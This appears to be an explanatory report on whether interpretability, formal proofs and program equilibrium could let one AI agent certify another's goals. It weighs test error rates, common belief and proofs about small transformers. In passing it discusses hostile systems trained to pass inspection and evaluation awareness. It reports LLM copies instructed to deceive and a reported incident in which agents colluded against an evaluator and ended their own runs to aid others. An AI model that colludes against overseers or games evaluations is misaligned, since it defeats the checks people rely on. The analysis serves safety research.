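# Whether interpretability could let one AI system certify another's goals

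## What a counterparty would need to know, and how surely

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers therefore do not need to understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do, and in almost all cases do not. Most interpretability research tries to give that understanding to the people who build and use AI. The same tools might also help an AI system decide whether to rely on another one.

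Suppose two AI agents manage computing centres for rival firms. The firms would save money by pooling spare capacity, but this would give each agent access to the other's machines, which it could use to steal or sabotage. Before they agree, the owner of one agent offers to let the other side inspect the numbers that make it up. The side deciding whether to accept the deal is the counterparty, and the agent it inspects is the target. The counterparty wants to know the target's goals, meaning what the target steers towards across many situations, including ones it has not yet met. It needs to distinguish a compatible target, which will keep the deal, from a hostile one, which will break it as soon as it benefits from doing so. Certifying the target means establishing a claim about its goals with an error rate low enough for the stakes.

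### What there is to inspect

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how it computes and stay the same from one task to the next. Its activations are the internal numbers it produces while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. White-box methods examine weights or activations, while black-box methods examine only inputs and outputs. In a black-box test, the examiner asks questions, stages situations and observes how the network responds.

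Someone with a copy of the weights can use both kinds of method. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents consist of code that other agents could in theory read, and that anyone who cannot understand the code can still run it many times on different inputs. Human negotiators cannot do either to each other. When they wrote, however, the idea that agents might build trust by reading each other's code had not been applied in practice.

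One obstacle is that a network's activations, the raw numbers it computes, mean very little by themselves. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for one. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many separate features, each of which a person can often give a meaning, such as "text about Paris" or "a request for medical advice". A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether the model is lying. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes pick up correlations, so a lie probe may be responding to something that only happened to accompany lying in its training examples.

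The counterparty could also ask the other system about its goals. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for studying models by talking with them, but concedes that this depends on the model's cooperation. For a model that deceives deliberately and well, it recommends inspecting the internals instead, for example by auditing for hidden goals. That recommendation applies to a deal that either side could betray.

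To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a particular flaw, such as a secret objective. They often report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

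### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that cooperating with a compatible target brings the counterparty a gain g, that cooperating with a hostile one costs it a loss L, and that declining the deal brings nothing either way. If h is the probability that the target is hostile, going ahead is worth on average

(1 − h) × g − h × L,

which is above zero only when h is below g/(g + L). When gain and loss are equal, the counterparty can tolerate any chance of hostility under 50%. With g = 1 and L = 99 the threshold is 1%.

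The sociologist James Coleman's essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, from the early 1980s, treated placing trust as a bet. Trust is worth placing when P/(1 − P) exceeds L/G, where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, and this rearranges to the threshold above. Coleman's main example is a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros who, one Friday afternoon, committed £200,000 based on a phone call so that a Dutch shipyard would release a Norwegian client's ship. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but only roughly how much it could gain from the client's future business. If that business was worth £2,000, he needed to be about 99% sure of the client.

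Hambros could draw on what it knew about shipowners, but an AI agent that meets another for the first time has only what it can see, and the more certainty it demands, the more it has to see. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated this with small programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each program gets an imperfect signal of which program it is facing. It cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with, if it could identify it, reaches a threshold called its caution. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone) once a signal about behaviour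 removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 0.8 the figure was 48%, and at 1 the signal had to remove all of it. These numbers come from a library of eight toy programs and there is no reason to expect the same ones in neural networks, but it seems likely that more cautious agents would still need more information.

Refusing every deal also has a downside. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game alongside a teammate whose reliability the experimenters had scripted. The model that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions won every scenario with adversity in it, while the model that never formed trust lost all of them, with 99% of its deaths coming from the penalty for indecision. But the game penalized indecision heavily, and the ranking could easily reverse if a betrayal lost 99 times what a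 successful deal gained.

### What a clean result is worth

Let the chance that the target is hostile be 10% before anyone looks inside. The counterparty has a test that catches 90% of hostile systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the target comes out clean. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, yields

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%.

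Among 1,000 targets in the same example, 100 are hostile and 10 of these pass the test, while 900 are harmless and 855 of these pass. So 10 of the 865 clean results, or about 1.2%, belong to hostile systems. That is far below the initial 10% but still above the 1% threshold. A counterparty that went ahead on such results would lose about 0.16 per deal on average, where a successful deal is worth 1.

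Now suppose that the test actually catches only half of hostile systems. Then 50 of them pass, and a system with a clean result has a 50 in 905 chance, or about 5.5%, of being hostile. The average loss per deal grows to 4.5. The counterparty would notice no difference, because it ran the same test on the same target and got the same answer.

| Hostile systems caught | Harmless systems wrongly flagged | Chance of hostility after a clean result |
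|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.12% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.14% |

False alarms barely affect the last column. Nearly everything depends on the rate of false reassurance, which is the share of hostile systems that get a verdict of "nothing wrong". Write m for that rate and f for the rate of false alarms. A clean result multiplies the odds of hostility by m/(1 − f), so the counterparty can go ahead only if m is below

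(g/L) × ((1 − h)/h) × (1 − f).

In the example the limit is 8.6%, so the test's 10% is slightly too high. If L were 9,999 instead of 99, the limit would be about 0.09%, or roughly one hostile system in 1,170.

It is hard to show that a test is that good. To be 95% confident that the rate of false reassurance is under 8.6%, an examiner would have to try the test on 34 hostile systems and catch every one. For the higher stakes, the examiner would need about 3,500 hostile systems and again no misses. Even a flawless record on that scale would only describe the systems in the trial. Detection rates come from known cases, usually model organisms, and the counterparty is worried about a hostile system that nobody has identified, whose goals may have arisen in some quite different way. A test might well catch 90% of the model organisms and 50% of the systems that matter, and then the published figure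 supports a belief of 1.2% where 5.5% would be right. (How often real probes go wrong is a matter for the section on lie detection.)

A high AUROC is not enough either. Suppose a detector gives nine in ten hostile systems a higher score than any harmless system, but the tenth is indistinguishable from a harmless one. Its AUROC is 0.95, which most people would call excellent. Yet wherever the examiner draws the line between "flagged" and "clean", at least 1.1% of the clean systems are hostile. A stricter line removes harmless and hostile systems from the clean group in equal proportion, so the hostile share never falls below the counterparty's threshold.

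A second test helps if it fails on different systems from the first. Two independent tests, each as good as the 90% test above, would reduce the chance of hostility after two clean results to about 0.12%. If both overlook the same 10% of hostile systems, the second adds almost nothing. Independence is hard to achieve here, because a system that hides its goals well enough to fool one method may fool others for the same reason.

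*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probability thresholds for a physician who suspects a disease. It is best to withhold treatment below the lower threshold and to treat straight away above the higher one. A test is worth ordering only between the two, where its result can change what the physician does. By that standard, the 90% test in the example is useless to the counterparty, because it should refuse the deal whether the result is bad or clean.

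### Five requirements

A method that could certify goals for a deal of this kind would have to meet five requirements:

1. The claim it supports is about goals, and goes beyond individual features or single statements.
2. It can clear a harmless system as well as accuse a harmful one.
3. It still works when the other side knew about the test and prepared the system for it.
4. It covers situations that the target has not yet met, including those with real stakes.
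5. Each side can rely on the other's having the same assurance.

The weights that the counterparty inspects must also be the ones that later run, and cryptographic proofs might guarantee this. The owner must be willing to show the weights, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) warns that not every agent will be.

Goals are hard to infer because the same finding can be compatible with different goals. An examiner might find a feature for deception in the target, but a harmless model also needs one to summarise a spy novel. A probe might establish that the target told the truth when it said it would honour the contract. That is useful evidence, but it covers one statement at one moment, and the target may sincerely intend to honour the contract until a better offer arrives. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making partly as being able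 to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Certifying goals requires something close to that ability, at least for every input on which betrayal would be tempting.

Clearing a system of hostile goals requires a more thorough method than finding one. If an examiner finds a plan to betray inside a network, the discovery is important even if the method was patchy. Finding nothing is informative only if the method would probably have turned up a hostile goal had one existed, and judging that requires some idea of how much of the network the method leaves unexamined. Incompleteness is therefore a second weakness of conversation as a method. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* accepts that an interactive approach may sacrifice completeness. Much auditing can do without it because the purpose is to find problems for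 developers to fix, but staking a deal on the absence of a problem is more demanding.

A test can become worthless if the other side prepares for it. If the target's owner has a copy of the test, the owner can keep retraining the system until it passes. Once hostile systems pass as often as harmless ones, a clean result leaves the chance of hostility at 10%, where it started. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related theorem. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, it could instead submit one that looks the same to its opponent but does whatever the player likes. The opponent can respond only to what it sees, so the swap doesn't change its response. When both players have undetectable deviations, inspection leaves the game's pure equilibrium outcomes unchanged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual betrayal. The theorem covers the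 extreme case, in which players can make any change without being detected. For real neural networks, we don't yet know how hard it is to make a hostile system look harmless from the inside, and a certificate would need to establish this for each method it relies on.

Black-box tests are especially unreliable in predicting what the target will do in situations it has not met. If the counterparty sees only how the target behaves on a set of test inputs, the target can do anything on other inputs, which Duclaux and colleagues use as their example of undetectable deviation. Such tests deter betrayal only if the target cannot tell the real occasion from a test. Current models sometimes can, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. The problem is worse when the stakes are high, because an examiner can write a scenario in which the target gains control of a rival's computing centre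 but cannot easily hand over a real one.

White-box methods have an advantage here in principle, because the weights already encode how the target will behave. But many white-box tools read activations, which exist only for inputs that somebody has supplied. A probe run only on a thousand harmless conversations has not been tested on the activations that would accompany a betrayal. It might still work on them, but assuming so means guessing how the probe generalises, and the certificate was supposed to replace guesses of that sort.

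### Assurance on both sides

The calculations so far assumed that only one side decides. In most deals both sides do, and a partner that backs out from doubt often does as much damage as one that betrays. For instance, the counterparty may have already opened its machines in return for access it never gets. So the counterparty has to predict whether the target will go ahead, which depends on what the target believes about the counterparty, including what it believes about the counterparty's beliefs.

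*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows what knowledge makes two players' expectations of each other fit together. Each player has a payoff function, which records how much it values each outcome and is the nearest thing in the theory to an AI system's goals. Each also has a conjecture, a probability distribution over what the other will do. A player is rational if it picks the action with the best expected payoff given its beliefs. If each player knows both payoff functions and both conjectures, and knows that both players are rational, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, in which every action that either player thinks the other might take is a best reply.

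In outline, the proof takes two players, Rowena and Colin, and any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose. Colin knows that she is rational, what she wants and what she expects of him, so he knows that the action is her best reply to what she expects. The same reasoning works with the players swapped, and an equilibrium requires nothing more.

For the two agents, then, a perfect reading of goals would meet one of the three conditions. The counterparty would also have to know that the target pursues its goals competently, and what the target expects the counterparty to do. Even if all three are met, the equilibrium may not be a good one. If two harmless, fully transparent agents each expected the other to stay out, both would stay out, and both would have predicted correctly. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players must start from a common prior, so that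 they disagree only because they have seen different things. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, which means that all know them, all know that all know them, and so on.

Aumann and Brandenburger count a player as knowing something only if it assigns it probability 1. No inspection will deliver that. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, supplied a weaker condition that is more realistic. A claim is common p-belief if both sides give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to both doing so, and so on up. In the notation of Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, slightly simplified,

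Cᵖ(E) = Bᵖ(E) ∩ Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E)) ∩ Bᵖ(Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E))) ∩ …

Here E is the claim (for example, that the two agents are compatible), Bᵖ(E) is the set of circumstances in which both sides believe E with probability at least p, and ∩ means "and".

The right value of p follows from the trust threshold. Oyama's lecture slides on Monderer and Samet's result, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015), describe a game in which a player who goes ahead gains 1 − p if the other does too and loses p if not. A player who holds back gets nothing. Compatible players can go ahead together in equilibrium if and only if their compatibility is common p-belief. Dividing g and L by their sum turns the agents' deal into this game, with p equal to L/(g + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, p is 0.99, and it is not enough for each agent to be privately 99% sure that they are compatible.

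False alarms, which hardly mattered when one side was deciding, become a serious obstacle when both must decide. Suppose two agents test each other privately and both get clean results. The first agent knows that it is harmless, but also that the other's test wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. It can therefore be at most 95% sure that the other got a clean result and will go ahead. It needs to be 99% sure, so the deal fails even though both agents are harmless and both passed.

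Showing both results to both sides would remove this doubt, and Monderer and Samet's other description of common p-belief explains why. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) calls an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If a p-evident event also makes both sides sufficiently sure of the claim, then each is sufficiently sure that the other is too, and so on without end. A joint audit, with both agents present when the results appear, is roughly such an event.

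Separate audits that nearly agree may be no substitute for a shared result. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two people each read a number between 0 and 1, and a claim rules out some small range of values. If both are sure to read the same number, the claim is common p-belief whenever it is true. If their readings can differ by a tiny random amount, the claim is never common p-belief for any p above one half. Someone whose reading is close to the excluded range has to allow that the other's reading lies inside it, someone a little further away has to allow that the other has that doubt, and so on across the whole scale. Two agents that score each other with their own instruments are in much the same position. In program equilibrium, each side reads the other's exact source code before acting, which removes the noise.

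## Programs that read each other's source code

Inspection provably makes cooperation safe in one setting. Two players play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each sends a computer program to choose on its behalf. Duclaux and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

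Defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating, so two players who choose independently both get 0 points, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Leaving the choice to a program does not change this by itself. Caspar Oesterheld explains in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that it hardly matters whether a program cooperates at once or runs in circles ten times first. The important difference is that each program receives the other's source code as input before it picks a move. A player who submits a different program may then also change what the opponent does, which is impossible in the ordinary game.

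Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player kept theirs.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2.

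If one of them submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent defects. The most anyone can get against a defector is 0, which is less than 2, so neither gains by deviating. This holds for every possible replacement, and nobody has to work out what the replacement does or why its author chose it.

The method is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable breaks the match. Two firms that had the same idea independently would almost certainly write different code, so their programs would defect against each other. The program also defects against one that always cooperates. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect as well.

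### Cooperating on proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other instead of comparing texts. Their programs had unlimited time and memory, so nobody could build one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed versions with a limit. Their main example is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Given a limit of k characters, it works as follows:

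1. It reads the opponent's source code.
2. It goes through every text of up to k characters, looking for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.
3. If it finds one, it cooperates. If it doesn't, it defects.

The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe any computer program once it is encoded as a number. The opponent can therefore be written in a different programming language and look nothing like DUPOC.

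If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate, so it never gets the −1. Its rate of false reassurance, which the previous section's calculations depended on, is therefore zero, provided that the code it reads is the code that runs.

The outcome is much less obvious when DUPOC meets another DUPOC. Each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. A proof would apparently have to show that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on forever, which would not fit into k characters. Both searches would then fail, and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% gave that answer.

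For large enough k, both programs in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", it can also prove C.

Here, let C be the sentence "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC". The condition holds, because anyone can see from the code that a short enough proof of C would make the program cooperate. Leaving the length limit aside for a moment, the proof of C goes like this:

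1. Construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians have a standard technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof step by step yields a second proof, of the fact that Ψ has a proof. Put this together with Ψ itself and the result is a proof of C. So if Ψ has a proof, C has one too.
3. If C has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes C true. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true.
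4. That is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 2 and 3 have just proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, C is true, and the whole argument is a proof of it.

A single self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain, so the reasoning doesn't go on forever. The bounded version of the theorem must also show that the argument fits within k characters. It does for large k because the argument mentions k only as a number, and numbers are short to write. A limit of a billion characters, for example, takes ten digits. The length of the proof grows roughly like a power of the number of digits in k, so k soon becomes much larger than the proof's length.

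Searching billions of texts in alphabetical order is hopeless in practice, and Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do rather than running them. But the theorem holds whatever the search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. This is encouraging for a counterparty, because the target's owner could do the hard work of finding the proof and the counterparty would only have to check it.

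The result also holds when the programs behave somewhat randomly. In a variant, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

DUPOC is also unusually good at giving both sides assurance. Each program can prove what the other will do, including the result of the other's search, so the private doubts that undermined common p-belief do not arise.

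### Harmless programs that fail the test

A program that is never falsely reassured can still defect against partners that would have cooperated. One such partner is CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC. CUPOD sounds friendlier, and it never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. Yet two CUPODs with a large proof-search limit defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. With a very small limit they can't prove anything, so they cooperate, which means that better inspection ends their cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions that get along mainly because they do not understand each other.

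Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what DUPOC does against CUPOD. They set up a proof system in which swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. Swapping those symbols in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it takes 3 points from CUPOD, which cooperates.

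In other cases a proof may exist but be too long. One example involves a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CUPOD, which it identifies by searching for a proof. Against DUPOC this search fails, so the program cooperates. To establish this, DUPOC has to prove within k characters that a search of up to k characters finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that this cannot always be possible. Their argument uses a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. If a short proof could always establish that a search had failed, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and its search would have found it.

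Even when a program is only a few lines long and all of its code is visible, showing that something is absent can take more work than looking for it. Whether DUPOC can clear the program in this example is related to an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system contains no short contradiction.

People also easily misjudge such programs, even when they wrote the code themselves. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone, given a large enough limit. The statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true in logic when I do not cooperate. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true,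 and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

To guard against such slips, Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models produced most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. It does not matter who wrote a proof if the checker accepts it, but readers still need to check that the ten underlying definitions mean what they should. Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself. The Lean proofs settle 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the unsolved problem.

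### When programs see only part of the code

Real agents can rarely read each other completely. The previous section's simulation with imperfect signals gives each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code, for example a 70% chance that the opponent is DUPOC and a 30% chance that it always defects. More cautious programs must be more certain before they cooperate.

The eight programs included DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The researchers built beliefs that give more weight to programs similar to the true opponent, and measured similarity in two ways. One counts the opponents in the set that the two programs would treat differently. The other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. A parameter sets how sharp the beliefs are, from complete ignorance to certainty. The researchers tried 101 settings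 of it at each of nine levels of caution, and worked out the equilibria for each combination.

The paper also examines which equilibrium a population would reach under replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which players meet at random and a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. With full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in complete cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in all of them, usually alongside programs that defectors could have exploited if those programs had been on their own.

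With partial information, cooperation appeared suddenly at a threshold. For a signal about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium just below 48%, and at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. The table gives the threshold for each kind of signal.

| Caution | Uncertainty a signal about behaviour must remove | Uncertainty a signal about code must remove |
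|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Once full cooperation had appeared, it remained possible at every higher level of transparency. Below that point, populations nearly always defected, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. This pattern depends partly on how the researchers treated two pairings whose outcomes rest on the unsolved problem in logic. They assumed that DUPOC does not find the proofs it needs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperation also appears and disappears at low transparency.

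DUPOC also loses its guarantee when it has only partial information. It can still prove things about each candidate opponent, but the actual opponent may be a different program. It therefore has to rely on the signal, which brings back the error rates that proof was supposed to remove.

Duclaux and colleagues see these results mainly as a warning. Some AI safety methods rely on agents to check or argue against one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and "cooperation" means covering for each other. The researchers cite reports of a real incident in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together against an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If the toy results carry over to real systems, a tool that lets AI systems verify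 each other would also help them collude, and developers might want to limit what their agents can learn about each other.

### Language models as the programmers

People wrote most of the programs in this literature to demonstrate a point. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could understand such code. Each model saw one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments from the code, and in the hardest version they also replaced every name with a meaningless string.

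The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when only the programs' own names were disguised, and 84% of the time when everything was scrambled. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Still, with a 12% error rate, reading code is less reliable than proving something about it. A test that was wrong about 12% of hostile and 12% of harmless systems would be too unreliable for the deal in the previous section's example, which requires a test that misses at most 8% of hostile systems.

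Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other. Each copy wrote a Python program, which received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each copy could then study the other's last program and rewrite its own, for ten generations in all. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins at the owner's expense.

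The deceptive copies wrote feints into their programs, but they exploited the cooperative copies only moderately and did not do much better than their opponents. Programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first generation. After that, the copies mostly adapted between games to what they had seen of the opponent's strategy. When the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the average scores, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a wholly cooperative population and a wholly deceptive one were both stable. So readable code did not reliably favour honest copies. It is also unclear how much readable code contributed to the cooperation that occurred, since playing many rounds can sustain cooperation without it.

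### Verified actions in place of known goals

None of these programs determines its opponent's goals. DUPOC proves that a given program will make a given move against it in a given game. The payoffs do not appear in the programs that Duclaux and colleagues analyse. A compatible agent and a hostile one could submit the same source code, and DUPOC would be correct to treat them the same way.

Arguably, the counterparty does not need to know the target's goals at all. Goals matter to it because they help predict the target's behavior, and if it can prove what that behavior will be, they add nothing. Knowing the goals might even be less useful than having this proof, since an agent with compatible goals can still make a mistake, or pull out because it expects the other side to. The counterparty also has much less to inspect, because the target can write a short program for the deal and bind itself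 to it while keeping its own weights private. Even a hostile target has a reason to make this program easy to read, because DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify.

The approach does well on all five requirements except the one about goals. It can clear harmless programs, although it will fail to clear some of them. Preparing for the test does not help a hostile opponent, because soundness holds for any source code submitted. The proof covers the program's actual move rather than a trial run, and both sides can have the same assurance.

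All of this depends on the game having two moves, with everyone knowing in advance which one is betrayal. The firms that want to pool their computing centres have no complete list of what would count as betrayal. A proof that the other agent "will not steal" would need a definition of stealing that covers copying a file, inferring its contents from how long a job takes to run, and whatever else becomes possible during the five-year deal. If the definition leaves something out, the proof doesn't cover it, and a hostile agent would look for the gap. Knowing the other agent's goals would help in these cases, because an agent that wants the arrangement to work has a reason to behave well in situations that nobody wrote down.

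In narrow deals, then, verifying what an agent will do can replace knowing its goals. Two agents that swap a payment for a file can specify everything that would count as betrayal. The firms could try to narrow their deal too, for instance by allowing only a few operations on the shared machines, or by dividing the partnership into many small exchanges and verifying each. But they would lose some of the gains from pooling and have to negotiate every exchange. For an open-ended partnership, verifying a list of actions seems unlikely to be enough.

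### Building a successor together

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems could cooperate by merging instead. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the people who run the merged company may pursue their own interests. Dai argued that AI systems could avoid this drawback by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their two goals and handing over all their information and assets to it. They would check it only once, while building it.

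This would suit open-ended dealings, because the successor could handle unforeseen situations. The builders also wouldn't have to hand over their assets on trust, because they could design the successor to act purely for one of them if the other held back its assets. They would still have to agree on the weights, which might be hard to negotiate.

However, the two sides would still have to verify that the successor will pursue the agreed average. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. That seems right if the builders can write the goal into the design, since both sides would watch every step and could choose a design that is easy to check. It is much less clear for a neural network, because two agents could supervise every step of its training and still not know what goal the training had produced.

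In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino also questions whether advanced AI systems could prove things about each other's source code, because that "source code" is likely to be a neural network and it is not clear that proofs about one are computationally feasible. A reply notes that far more advanced systems might not be neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks, so whether any of this applies to them depends on what anyone can prove about a network from its weights.

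## Mathematical proofs about what a neural network does

DUPOC can reason about its opponents because each of them is a few lines of code. A trained network is also a program with fixed contents, so there are provable facts about how it behaves. But proving anything useful to a counterparty is hard for three reasons: the proofs take a lot of computation, some networks may be impossible to analyze by any practical method, and nobody has a formal statement of "this system has goal G".

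### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set out to prove that a given network's accuracy is at least some figure. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a very easy task, reading four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputting the largest. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

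One way is to run the network on every possible input, which gives an exact answer. For a sequence of four numbers, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each extra number multiplies the count by 64, and four was the longest sequence for which the researchers could feasibly do this.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers had to work out how the networks solve the task. Each network has one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. The weight grows about 3.4 times for each increase of 1 in a number's value, so the largest number dominates. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

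Because the attention head takes a weighted average, a network that answers correctly on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be correct on the more complicated sequences that combine them. A proof that checks only the simple sequences takes about 4 million times less computation, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume that whatever the simplification leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

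| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one more part and bound its error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Every row uses the same networks with different proofs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among short proofs that relied on the same simplification, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that worked in the simplified way.

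Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with an argument that the calculation never overestimates the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers misunderstand the mechanism, the bound they get is weak but still valid. A counterparty would value this because such a misunderstanding could not falsely reassure it.

However, a bound on average accuracy gives the counterparty much less than it needs. A network with 95.3% accuracy could be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a hostile agent may need only one input to betray the counterparty.

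### Why leftover errors add up

The short proofs do badly because of the parts of the network that nobody can explain. In these networks, attention depends on the product of four matrices (grids of weights). The product's main pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring everything else causes little error.

Multiplying out the matrices takes work, though, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately. This introduces a small error in each, and the proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound on the total error is orders of magnitude above the true error, so the proof establishes nothing about accuracy.

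A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason for the errors to cancel.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a limit on the error after each layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

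Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and eₗ is the new error from simplifying that layer. If each layer can at most double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 30 layers is above 10 million, even if the actual error stays tiny.

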